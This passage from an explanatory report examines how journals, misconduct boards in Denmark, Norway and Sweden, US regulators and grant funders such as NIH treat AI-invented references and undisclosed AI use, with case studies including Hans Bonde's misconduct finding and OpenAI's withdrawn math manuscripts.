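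The committee also found that Schnell had broken The Washington Post's AI policy with an opinion piece he published there, that he was not forthcoming about his use of AI, and that he had fallen short of Dartmouth's standards of conduct. The review was not a disciplinary hearing, and the committee recommended no action against him. It looked at only some of his 30 or more recent writings, and he did not hand over the logs of his personal AI accounts. It chose not to use AI-detection software and relied on his correspondence and his Claude logs from Dartmouth's system.

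The president did not ask the committee whether the chemistry article was correct. Schnell appears to have done some checking, since in the logs he told Claude to list its changes so he could look at them. But verifying every word would not by itself have satisfied the journal's disclosure rule.

Authors can also fail to verify their references. According to Retraction Watch, the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper by a high school student who had used generative AI to find and understand his sources and had not verified the references. Even with full disclosure, the paper would still have cited sources that do not exist.

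### When the developer publishes the work

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems and made clear that they were all the work of a model not yet available to the public. It warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026).

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or clarify assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised and expected people to find more errors. The sign error was an ordinary mistake,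 not a fabricated claim, but someone still has to be accountable for it.

OpenAI can be held accountable in ways its model can't, because it is a legal entity with money and a reputation to lose. It also corrected the record quickly. But authorship requires more than accountability, so the company doesn't qualify as an author.

Mathematicians traditionally require more. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, describes the norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A company can take responsibility for a proof that nobody on its staff understands. For such proofs, AGMAI wants developers to publish the prompts, report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, deposit the papers somewhere that no AI company controls,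 and help pay for the work of understanding them.

OpenAI followed this advice in part. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results and published figures on how many problems the model had attempted. But it put the manuscripts in its own repository, while saying it was exploring alternatives that mathematicians would host. It released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

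Computer-checked proofs reduce the need to trust an author. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so it would catch a sign error that breaks the argument. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. The correctness of those proofs doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI understood them.

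A person still has to check that the statement Lean verified is the one the paper announces. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, warns that errors can enter when a concept is translated between its human and computer versions. The check can be short. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's main library, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

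Lean doesn't check references, though, so a proof that is correct in every step could still credit its main idea to a paper that does not exist. One of OpenAI's 14 revisions corrected an outdated citation. Most other sciences have no equivalent check even for their main results, because no program can determine from a manuscript whether the patients in a trial were real.

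## When an invented reference is research misconduct

A paper's coauthors may all have to help correct an invented reference in it. A finding of research misconduct is much more serious, because it is a formal judgment against a person and can end a career. Universities and national boards have begun to decide whether invented references justify that finding, and so far they have reached different conclusions.

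### What a misconduct finding requires

Rules on misconduct differ between countries, but most have four requirements. The researcher must have committed a prohibited act, such as making up data, and been sufficiently at fault. The act must have been serious enough, and the evidence must meet a standard of proof.

In the United States, the federal regulation 42 CFR Part 93 covers research that the Public Health Service supports. It prohibits fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". An act is misconduct only if the researcher committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A 2024 revision, which institutions have had to follow since January 2026, defined recklessness for the first time, as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

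Honest error, such as accidentally pasting the wrong entry from a reference list, is not misconduct under Part 93. But a scientist who knows that chatbots invent references and submits a chatbot's list without looking at it may be reckless, even if they sincerely hope that every entry is real.

For a finding of misconduct, Part 93 requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. This is a test of how the researcher behaved, and there is no separate test of how much the act affected the research. The institution must show that misconduct is more likely than not and consider any credible evidence of honest error.

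Under Danish and Norwegian law, gross negligence is enough for misconduct, so a researcher can commit it without being aware of the risk that a reference is invented. A scientist who had never heard that chatbots make things up could not be reckless about it, but might still be grossly negligent in submitting a paper that cites ten sources they had not read. In Denmark, an act of only minor importance to the research is not misconduct, and universities can deal with it as "questionable research practice". In Norway, the breach of research ethics must be serious, and the facts must be clearly more probable than not.

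The act also has to take place in research. The Danish Board on Research Misconduct's annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, 2026), describes a complaint that a researcher had misrepresented a clinical trial in a written statement for a lawsuit. The board refused to consider the complaint because the statement was not a scientific product.

Invented references are unusually easy to prove, since a search can show that no such work exists, while invented data are harder to prove. In another Danish case, a scientist had reported nine animals in each experimental group, but the files contained data from fewer. The board could not rule out that the scientist had measured the same animal several times and mistakenly counted each measurement as a separate animal, so it did not find fabrication. With an invented reference, the difficulty is usually showing how it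 got into the document and what the author knew.

### The American notice of May 2026

Part 93 prohibits making up "data or results", and a reference is not obviously either. In May 2026, staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases under Part 93, published reminders about AI. They wrote that it "could constitute data fabrication" to present nonexistent AI-generated references "overtly as real".

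In the notice, the two agencies warn how they may read the regulation, but they do not change the definition, and "could" lets them decide that a particular reference was not data. The word "overtly" adds some uncertainty, because every reference in a published list is presented as real, including an invented one that the author believes is real. The agencies also say that researchers may commit misconduct when they depart from accepted practices intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so an invented reference would not be misconduct without intent, knowledge or recklessness.

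An author can't escape responsibility by arguing that the model invented the reference. The National Science Foundation, another large American funder, defines misconduct to include what a person commits "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", and it names AI-based tools as an example. The definition appears in a policy notice that NIH quotes.

### Ten invented passages in Denmark

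Hans Bonde, a sports historian, was a professor at the University of Copenhagen until January 2025. He submitted a journal manuscript whose introduction contained ten invented passages and references, all generated with AI. One cited a work by "John Doe", a placeholder name for an unidentified person. The journal's editor discovered the errors, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript.

In May 2025 the Danish board found that Bonde had committed research misconduct. This was its first such finding in a case involving AI, according to University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*. He has admitted making mistakes, as B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026) reported, but denies that they were serious enough to be misconduct.

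Danish law defines fabrication as the "undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data". The board read "data" broadly and held that producing and using invented references without disclosing it is fabrication. Earlier that year, it had taken the same view of a grant application but cleared the applicants because they had not been grossly negligent.

The word "undisclosed" is unlikely to give many authors a defence. Bonde disclosed neither the inventions nor his use of AI. Even if he had added a general statement that he used a chatbot, readers would not have known that the work by John Doe did not exist.

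The board decided that Bonde had been at least grossly negligent. It regarded AI's tendency to give false answers as a known problem and took his experience as a researcher into account. Bonde said he had been under personal pressure and stress, which a doctor and a psychologist had documented. The board generally gives such circumstances no weight when it judges fault.

Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed then considered whether the invented references mattered enough to count as research misconduct. To decide this, the board looks at their number, nature and significance for the scientific message. The references were in the introduction, which the board said influences the design of the research. It concluded that they were not wholly peripheral and had more than minor importance.

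#### The dispute over "data"

Bonde asked the board to reopen the case in September 2025. The board refused in November because he had presented no new information. University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, has since submitted another request, which the board's secretariat confirms it has received. Christoffersen acknowledges that there are again no new facts. He relies on a 36-page legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, who wrote it unpaid at Bonde's request. If the board refuses again, Bonde can go to court, where Nielsen expects him to win.

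Nielsen argues that data are the material a researcher studies, such as measurements or historical sources. The invented references were supplementary literature, so on his reading Bonde did not fabricate data. Thomas Riis, another law professor at the university and a former chair of its committee on questionable research practice, disagrees. He told University Post that, according to the preparatory documents for the Danish law, "data" should be read broadly to include every undisclosed construction.

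Riis has the better argument about Danish law if the documents are as he describes them. Nielsen's reading is closer to how most scientists use the word, and it may be more persuasive in the United States, where the definition refers to "data or results".

Neither reading suits every kind of paper, because references serve different purposes. In a systematic review, the cited studies are the data, and an invented study can change the conclusion just as an invented patient can change the result of a trial. In a laboratory paper, a background reference may support a sentence that nothing else depends on. Hosseini drew this distinction when he objected that the Lancet audit had counted both kinds together. Judging references by their purpose would make an invented study in a review count as fabrication even under Nielsen's narrow definition, while many invented background references would fall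 outside that definition.

This would not entirely settle Bonde's case, because the board found that he had constructed passages of text as well as references. A made-up statement about earlier research misinforms readers even if somebody deletes its reference.

#### The objections on fault and importance

Christoffersen also argues that the board should have considered Bonde's condition when it decided how negligent he had been. The board handled the case entirely in writing, so it never heard Bonde's own account. A court can reduce a penalty because of illness or family strain, as California's bar court did for Ardestani. A misconduct board has to answer yes or no, so it can allow for these only by finding that the negligence was not gross. It should at least consider medical evidence before rejecting it. Still, a researcher who is too unwell to check a manuscript can usually submit it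 later.

Christoffersen also argues, less convincingly, that the references were too absurd to do any damage because such obvious nonsense could never have passed peer review. Riis calls this type of argument invalid, and reviewers have already missed references to "Firstname Lastname" and, apparently, "J. Doe".

Christoffersen is more persuasive about what the introduction could have affected. Bonde's manuscript was an English adaptation of an article he had already published in Danish, so the passages he added to the introduction could hardly have influenced the design of the research. The board had given that influence as its reason for treating an introduction as important. The added passages could still have misled readers about what other researchers had found.

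The request also compares Bonde's case with the board's December 2025 decision on a doctoral thesis containing 38 plagiarized passages. The board found gross negligence there too, but considered the plagiarism of minor importance because most of it was in a background chapter and none was in the author's own analysis. Earlier in 2025, it had found misconduct over nine plagiarized passages in another thesis, some of which were in parts containing analysis and reflection. The board therefore seems to give more weight to where plagiarized passages appear than to how many there are, and on that basis Bonde might have expected some leniency.

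Christoffersen thinks plagiarism is worse than what Bonde did. Plagiarism does more harm to the original author, who loses credit. But plagiarized background text is often accurate, so it can give readers a fair account of earlier work, which an invented passage can't do. That is a good reason for the board to be stricter about invention than about plagiarism, and a better one than the influence of introductions on research design.

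### Six invented references in Norway

In February 2025, a college warned the library at another Norwegian institution about the references in an article on health and social care. Library staff and a colleague in research support found five references to works that did not exist, and then a sixth in another article. The first author of both articles was a doctoral candidate, and the second was the candidate's supervisor, a professor.

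The two authors suggested that the errors arose while they were revising the articles, reordering the references and translating titles. They also mentioned a company that had edited the language. The institution asked the company, which replied that it is cautious about changing references and marks all its edits. The candidate later blamed carelessness and a failing memory, and denied using AI.

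The faculty concluded that both authors had committed a less serious breach of research ethics, though it considered the case borderline. The institution's research ethics committee went further and found that both had committed misconduct. It thought AI was clearly the most probable cause of the invented references and did not believe the authors' explanations. It also faulted them because the references named real researchers, which linked those researchers to misconduct. The committee recommended retracting the article that contained five of the invented references.

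Both authors appealed to Granskingsutvalget, Norway's national committee for investigating research misconduct. In March 2026 the committee reversed the finding against the candidate (*Uttalelse i klagesak*, case 2026/7). It agreed that there had been a breach but did not consider it serious, so it found no misconduct.

#### How the committee measured importance

The committee reasoned that the core of fabrication is making up data or information. Made-up details are at its outer edge when they resemble sloppiness and matter less to the knowledge the research is meant to advance. The committee placed invented references in an introduction's summary of earlier research at this outer edge, because such a summary is not research data as such.

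Whether invented references amount to misconduct depends on how much they affect the account of earlier research or the analysis. The committee said that invented references in an introduction would clearly be fabrication if they supported claims with no basis in real literature or gave a distorted picture of what is known.

For four of the six references, the authors identified real works that they said they had meant to cite. In two of those, the author and year in the text were already right, although one name was in Norwegian instead of English. The authors deleted the other two, which appeared alongside genuine ones. The corrections changed only one word of the articles' text. The committee concluded that the invented references had made very little difference and were closer to carelessness than to making up data.

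This test usefully looks at what happened to the science, but it relies on real sources that the authors propose only after someone has found the invented ones. A language model tends to produce statements that are common in a field, so an author can often find a real paper that supports one, even a paper they had never read. Judge Manasco attributed this to luck when Butler Snow offered a similar defense. A stronger test would require evidence that the author had the real source before publication, such as notes or a saved copy.

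The committee also described a harm that the corrections don't undo. Well-known names in the invented references could make the articles' claims look better supported than they were, and readers couldn't trace those claims to a source. The committee treated this as a breach of good citation practice.

The decision conflicts less with Bonde's case than the different outcomes suggest. The Danish board found that the passages themselves were fictitious, while the Norwegian authors' sentences stayed almost unchanged once they had real references. If Bonde's passages had no basis in real literature, they would probably have counted as fabrication in Norway too.

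#### Who should have noticed

Granskingsutvalget did not have to decide whether the candidate had been grossly negligent, because it had already found that the breach was not serious. It still called the candidate negligent for failing to notice the invented references before publication. It found no clear evidence of how they had arisen, but held that authors must keep track of their sources and review the text regardless of how an error arises. The candidate had several chances to notice, since the article contained five invented references. The committee partly excused the candidate because the references looked real.

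The candidate had asked for a more lenient standard because they were still training as a researcher, spent a quarter of their working time in another job, and rarely attended research group meetings. The committee gave these reasons no weight because Norwegian universities teach citation practice from the bachelor's level.

The supervisor's appeal led to a separate opinion, Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak* in case 2026/6. The supervisor argued that academics do not check their co-authors' references, and had asked the institution's vice-rector for research at a meeting, who said they had never done so. The committee did not accept that this was the general practice. It read ICMJE's authorship rules as making co-authors jointly responsible, and suggested that authors who want to divide the responsibility should make an agreement they can document.

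The committee held that an experienced researcher who is both supervisor and co-author must take more care than either role alone would require. It found that the supervisor had been negligent to "a certain degree" but had not committed misconduct. In 2024 it had found another supervisor in the same double role grossly negligent for missing plagiarism. It explained that invented references of this kind are a less serious breach, so it expected less of the supervisor in detecting them. That reasoning is hard to follow, because nobody knows how serious an error is before finding it. A better reason for leniency is that the references looked genuine.

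The vice-rector's answer could matter more under American rules, which require a significant departure from accepted practices for a finding of misconduct. If senior scientists rarely open the sources their co-authors cite, a supervisor who doesn't open them has not departed far from accepted practice, even if that practice is bad.

### A dismissed case in Sweden

In February 2026, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, published *The AI Paradox*, a book for general readers. Someone complained to Npof, the national misconduct board. The University of Borås' *Research misconduct investigation* describes Npof as a government agency established in January 2020. Under Swedish law, misconduct requires at least gross negligence.

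The complaint listed six notes citing nonexistent sources and alleged that AI had generated parts of the text, according to PCh24.pl's *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026). Dignum replied in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that AI had not invented the references and that they had converted incorrectly when she used LaTeX, a typesetting program. She had used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to polish her English, which she estimated affected at most 10% of the text.

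Npof dismissed the case, as Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reported on September 21. Dignum again denied that the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes".

Boards can test an explanation like hers. Authors who use LaTeX usually keep their references in a separate file, and if the conversion went wrong, the correct entries should still be there, whereas a reference that a chatbot invented has no correct entry. Boards may need such evidence more often, since the head of Npof's secretariat told reporters in August that it was seeing more cases involving irregular references.

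The table compares the four researchers' cases.

| Researcher | Invented or disputed items | Researcher's account | Findings on fault and importance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Bonde, Denmark | Ten passages with references in a submitted manuscript | Admitted a mistake; cited pressure and stress | At least gross negligence; more than minor importance | Misconduct |
| Doctoral candidate, Norway | Six references in two published articles | Blamed carelessness and memory; denied using AI | Negligence; very limited importance | Breach, but no misconduct |
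| Supervisor, Norway | The same six references | Had left those parts of the text to the candidate | A certain degree of negligence; very limited importance | Breach, but no misconduct |
| Virginia Dignum, Sweden | Six notes in a published book, according to the complaint | Blamed conversion and editing errors; denied fabrication | No finding against her | Dismissed |

### Whether admitting AI use makes things worse

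Courts often treat lawyers who confess promptly more leniently. Researchers have less reason to expect leniency, because a confession can give the institution the evidence it needs. Under Part 93, the institution must show that the researcher was indifferent to a known risk, and a researcher who admits pasting in a chatbot's references provides much of that proof. If the researcher denies using AI, the institution needs other evidence, and invented references alone may not be enough.

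The Norwegian committee cleared the candidate on the question of importance, and would presumably have done so even if the candidate had admitted using a chatbot instead of denying it. The institution's own committee had spent some effort on whether the candidate used AI, but decided it didn't need an answer because so many errors went beyond ordinary carelessness, however they had arisen.

That approach is better for gross negligence, since the failure to open the sources is the same whether they came from a chatbot or a colleague. Riis made the same comparison when he told University Post that a researcher who gets a reference from a colleague also has to check the original source. Institutions could go further and promise to treat a quick, full account as evidence in the researcher's favor when they decide on consequences.

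### Whether to call it misconduct

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who have both edited medical journals, argued in 2026 that journals should retract papers with invented references and that institutions should treat such references as misconduct. Their proposal is much stricter than the Norwegian approach.

There are good reasons for a strict rule that treats any invented reference as misconduct. Scientists who cite a source assure readers that it exists and supports the claim. An author who has opened the source knows at least that it exists, but an author who lists an invented one has no basis for either assurance. The committee at the Norwegian institution thought that nonexistent sources reduce confidence in the truth of everything else in an article. A strict rule would also be simpler to apply than judging how much each reference mattered, and it would stop authors from excusing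 themselves by finding real sources afterwards.

The main objection is that a single label would then cover both a scientist who invents patients and one who cites a paper without opening it. Readers, employers and funders take a misconduct finding to mean something close to fraud, partly because such findings are rare. Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed decided 11 cases in 2025 and found misconduct in two, Bonde's and the thesis with nine plagiarized passages. The candidate in Norway also relied on a statement by the ministry behind the Norwegian law, which wanted to limit the term to the most serious breaches.

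A strict rule would also take a lot of time and work to apply fairly. The Norwegian case concerned six references, took 13 months and went through a faculty, an institutional committee and a national committee. Institutions could not investigate the thousands of published papers that contain an invented reference as thoroughly. They would probably either ignore most of them or take shortcuts in deciding who was at fault.

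Retraction is a separate decision from a misconduct finding, because its purpose is to tell readers whether they can rely on a paper. Granskingsutvalget saw no reason to retract the two Norwegian articles once the authors had corrected the references, though it wanted the publisher to issue corrected versions and take down the old ones. That is sensible if the data are sound and the claims have real support. Retracting a good clinical trial over one invented background reference would waste the participants' contribution. Retraction is the better choice for a paper whose references are mostly fabricated, like the surgical one that Topaz and colleagues found, because a correction would leave very little.

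On balance, whether an invented reference counts as research misconduct should depend on what the author invented and how much they knew. The term fits when an author invented the studies in a review or made up claims about earlier research, and either knew of the risk or was extremely careless. One or two invented background references for claims that real literature supports should normally lead to a correction and a recorded breach. Morten Rosenmeier, a Copenhagen law professor who chairs a committee on the protection of scientific work, told University Post that false data in an unimportant section may fall short of misconduct.

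This only works where institutions have a lesser category and use it. Denmark has a category called "questionable research practice", and Norway recognizes breaches that are not serious. Part 93 has no equivalent, although American institutions can apply their own standards of conduct. In Denmark, each university's own committee decides the less serious cases, and Riis sees a risk that the committees will treat similar uses of AI differently. Still, neither he nor Rosenmeier wants new provisions in the law. Danish boards have never had a fixed number of copied words that makes plagiarism misconduct, and Riis expects the boundary for AI errors to emerge case by case too.

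## What grant applicants promise, and what funders can do

Far fewer people read a grant application than a published paper, and most of them see it only once, whereas anyone can look up a paper's references years later. An application asks for money to do research rather than reporting research already done. The funder uses its account of earlier studies and pilot results to choose between projects, so a fabricated claim can divert money from an applicant who told the truth. The university usually submits the application and receives the money, and NIH treats the proposal as the joint idea of the institution and its research team.

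Applications are usually confidential, so outsiders can't audit them as Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million openly available biomedical papers. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) banned the agency's peer reviewers from using generative AI for their reviews. They can still search for a suspicious title by hand, but they can't ask a chatbot to go through the reference list. If an application fails, its invented references will probably never appear in print. They may not appear even if it succeeds, because researchers usually write new introductions for their papers.

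Sometimes no person reads the application. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI rejected half of the applications from cybersecurity researchers in a grant round funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, before anyone had looked at them. Unless such a system also checks sources, an invented pilot result could help an application get through.

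Funders can publish false references too. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), a court ruled against the US Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, over fake and misinterpreted studies in its calls for grant applications. An applicant who trusted such a call could copy a fake study from it.

### The promise on the form

On the standard form for US federal research grants, a university official certifies that the statements in the application are "true, complete and accurate to the best of my knowledge". According to the form, false statements can bring criminal, civil and administrative penalties. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, gives the university a similar assurance.

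This promise is weaker than the one lawyers make under Rule 11, because it doesn't mention a reasonable inquiry. The official rarely knows the science and can honestly sign without knowing that a reference is fake. The investigator is better able to check, but can also sign honestly after trusting a chatbot.

### NIH's limits on AI-written applications

In July 2025, NIH added a rule that it will not consider an application to be the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed the application or any section of it (NIH, 2025). The rule, in notice NOT-OD-25-132, applies to applications due from September 25, 2025. NIH accepts AI for "limited aspects" of the preparation.

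The same notice limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH had found evidence that AI tools let some investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Few people are likely to reach the limit, since NIH calculated in *Apply Responsibly* (2025) that only 1.3% of applicants had submitted more than six in 2024. The limit follows NIH's review schedule rather than the calendar year. According to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026), the 2027 allowance covers due dates from May 25, 2026 to May 7, 2027.

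If NIH detects AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the matter to the Office of Research Integrity to determine whether there was misconduct. Meanwhile, it can disallow costs (refuse to let the grant pay for them), withhold future awards, suspend all or part of the grant, or terminate it. Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* tells researchers that NIH *will* refer such cases, but NIH has said only that it may. Emory also points out that the Office of Research Integrity reviews possible misconduct even in unsuccessful applications.

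Most of these measures affect the university and everyone who works on the project. Terminating a grant may end the pay of technicians and students who never saw the application. Termination is still a reasonable response to an invented pilot study that won the grant, but a harsh one to a bad reference in the background section.

### Original but false, or accurate but unoriginal

NIH warns in the notice that AI can produce fabricated citations, but its new rule concerns originality, so an accurate application can still break it. NIH will not consider an application if a model wrote the whole research plan, even if the investigator then opened every source and corrected every mistake.

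Another investigator might write the plan alone and use a chatbot only to fill gaps in the reference list. This use of AI is probably limited enough for the application to count as original, but one of the added references may not exist.

UCSF makes each investigator certify that the final application contains their own original ideas and "is not substantially developed by AI". The second investigator could sign that truthfully with the invented reference still in the application. UCSF separately warns in its AI guidance that fabricated citations can lead to misconduct reviews, but this certification doesn't require anyone to have checked the citations.

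The originality rule also doesn't distinguish the source of an idea from the source of the text describing it. One scientist can have a new idea and let a model explain it, while another can take an idea from a model and write it up by hand. NIH says it uses the latest technology to detect AI-generated content. That technology might flag the first scientist's application and miss the second's, and it doesn't check whether references exist.

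NIH doesn't define "substantially" in the notice, so disclosing AI use is risky. In its May 2026 reminders, NIH advised researchers to describe clearly in their applications how they had used AI, but applicants who aren't sure how much use is allowed have a reason not to mention it. A better rule for preventing fabricated claims would ask for disclosure without making it grounds for rejection, and would require someone to confirm that every source exists.

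### Funders that put accuracy first

The European Commission's standard application form for Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, allows generative AI but makes applicants fully responsible for the whole proposal, including anything a model produced. They have to disclose which tools they used and how, and verify that any citations from those tools are accurate.

The Australian Research Council, a national funder, issued a less detailed policy in July 2023. It advised applicants to be cautious because AI output might be wrong or draw on other people's intellectual property. It also relied on a senior university official to certify that the people named in the application were responsible for its authorship and intellectual content.

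Neither approach depends on measuring how much of the text a model wrote. The Commission's approach is more useful against invented references because it tells applicants exactly what to check. NIH's is aimed more at the large number of applications that reviewers have to read, which the limit of six probably reduces more than the ban on AI-developed text does.

### Eight invented references and 20 partners

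Who counts as "the applicant" can be unclear when many organizations apply together. The Danish misconduct board faced this problem in February 2025, in cases 2024-10 and 2024-11, which concerned the same application for research funding.

The board could consider the application because Danish law counts requests for research funds as scientific products. *Afgørelse*, a decision by Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed on another complaint, quotes the statutory definition. The *Danish Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* also requires researchers to be honest when they apply for money.

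According to Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, an outside consulting firm was responsible for the application, which covered several research topics and involved 20 partners. The firm's tasks included writing the introduction, which contained eight references invented by generative AI. The application did not disclose the use of AI.

The accused researchers had not contributed to the introduction, and that was not their job. They had reviewed the whole application before submission, in line with their own internal guidelines.

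The board classed the references as fabrication, as it later did with Bonde's. It didn't matter that the research had not begun, because an application is part of planning research. To decide whether the researchers had been grossly negligent, the board considered what the references were like, where they appeared, how the partners had divided the work, and the firm's role and responsibility. It found no gross negligence and cleared the researchers of misconduct.

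#### Who was left to answer

The board had found a fabrication but had not found anyone guilty of misconduct. None of the 19 cases of questionable research practice that Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed lists for 2025 concerns this application.

The consulting firm was the obvious party to answer for text it was responsible for writing, but the summary from the Danish Board on Research Misconduct mentions no complaint against it. The board can only take cases about a researcher who contributed to the work. According to *Country Report Denmark* from ENRIO, a European network of research integrity offices, this covers PhD students, people with PhDs and others at a similar level. A consultant with a doctorate might therefore qualify, but one without research training probably would not, and neither would the firm.

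Clearing the researchers was defensible. The board called hallucination a known problem, but that is a warning only to people who know that somebody used AI, and the board's summary doesn't indicate that these researchers knew. Their review is the weaker part of their defense, because they either didn't look up the references or missed eight that did not exist. If their guidelines didn't require anyone to check the references, following them shows very little care about sources.

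American courts have been much stricter with lawyers who relied on a colleague's work. In *Lexos*, all five signers had broken the rule, although only one knew about the AI. Both Danish law professors who spoke to University Post said the researcher is ultimately responsible. That principle is easy to apply to Bonde, who wrote his own manuscript, but much harder to apply to 20 partners who each know one part of a project.

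Funders could close this gap without accusing anyone of misconduct. They could require the lead applicant to name the person who checked the references, and make the lead institution answer for the whole text, including anything a consultant wrote. If a false claim helped win the grant, the institution would have to repay the money whether or not its researchers were at fault. It could then try to recover the loss from the consultant under their contract.

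### When an application breaks the False Claims Act

In the United States, the government can also sue. The False Claims Act makes people and institutions liable if they knowingly submit a false claim for federal money, or knowingly make a false statement that is material to such a claim. They owe three times the government's loss, plus a fixed penalty for each claim. If NIH rejects an application, the government usually has no loss to triple, though a penalty is still possible in principle.

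"Knowingly" is broader in the Act than in ordinary speech. It covers people who know that a statement is false, people who deliberately avoid finding out, and people who recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government does not have to prove that they meant to defraud it. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu*, a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that whether defendants acted knowingly depends on what they actually thought and believed. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, but a person is reckless if, for example, they are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submit it anyway.

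A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. The Supreme Court called this standard demanding in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about unqualified staff at a mental health clinic. The government can't make a requirement material just by calling it material. If the government keeps paying in full after learning of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation wasn't material.

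#### A pilot study and a background reference

Suppose a university receives $2 million from NIH to test a drug, and the investigator used a chatbot to draft the grant application. The application describes a pilot study that never took place, in which 40 patients improved on the drug. It also cites a nonexistent paper for the number of people who have the disease, though the number is correct and several real papers support it.

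Both statements are false, so the outcome depends on knowledge and materiality. The investigator knows whether the team treated 40 patients, so if they read the passage and left it in, they knew it was false. If they submitted the chatbot's draft unread, aware that it might contain made-up results, they were at least reckless. The pilot study claim is also very likely to be material, because reviewers use early results to judge whether a project can work. If the whole grant counts as the government's loss, the university could owe $6 million plus penalties.

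The reference is a much weaker basis for a lawsuit. An investigator who pasted it in knowing that chatbots invent papers may have been reckless, but one who had never heard of the problem was only careless. Even if the government proved recklessness, it would struggle to show that the reference could have affected the award, since the number was right and reviewers would have scored the project the same way. That would change if the investigator had cited the invented paper as the only evidence that the drug was safe in people.

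NIH has said in its originality rule that it will not consider applications substantially developed by AI, which is good evidence that AI authorship matters to its decisions. An applicant who falsely told NIH that they had written their application themselves might therefore be easier to sue than one who cited a nonexistent paper, even if every fact in the AI-written application was true.

#### Cases so far

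No court appears to have decided a False Claims Act case over AI-invented material in a grant application. NIH does not mention the Act in its 2025 notice or its May 2026 reminders.

Older cases about fabrication by people suggest that invented data carry the greatest risk. In *United States ex rel. Jones v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2012), a statistician alleged that scientists had used falsified brain-scan measurements to support an NIH application. A federal appeals court overturned a ruling for the defendants because a jury could have found that the measurements were false. In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used falsified or fabricated data in connection with 30 federal grants.

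Both cases began with an insider. The Act has long allowed private people to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and the former Duke laboratory analyst who sued the university received about $33.75 million. Because so few outsiders can read an application, a colleague who knows that nobody ran the pilot study is often the person most likely to expose the false claim.

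## Whether penalties and checks prevent fabrication

Even a penalty as large as Duke's $112.5 million settlement deters only people who think they might be caught. A penalty's deterrent effect is roughly its size multiplied by the chance of detection. Someone tempted to skip checking weighs that against the time they would save.

### Why a small, certain fine can work better

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its time, to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. GPT-5.1, the newest of the eight, hallucinated 6.57% of its case citations. If each citation carries that risk independently, a brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing a false one.

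The rest of this example is illustrative. Suppose checking the brief takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $300, and courts notice one in 50 briefs with a false citation. With a fine of $15,500, as in Couvrette, the expected cost of not checking is 0.5 × 0.02 × $15,500 = $155. A lawyer who cares only about money would skip the check unless the fine exceeded $30,000. If the court's filing system caught every false citation, a fine of $1,000 would be enough to make checking worthwhile, because the expected cost of not checking would be 0.5 × 1 × $1,000 = $500.

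Nobody knows the real chance of detection, and lawyers also risk disciplinary referral, lost clients and having to pay their opponent's fees. In an Illinois case reported by Bloomberg Government, a firm and one of its partners together had to pay the opposing firm $59,500. That amount would be enough in this example, but a New York judge wrote in April 2025 that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000.

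The calculation also depends on people knowing the risk. Schwartz didn't know it when he researched the first filing, so he would have put the chance of being fined at about zero, however large the fine was.

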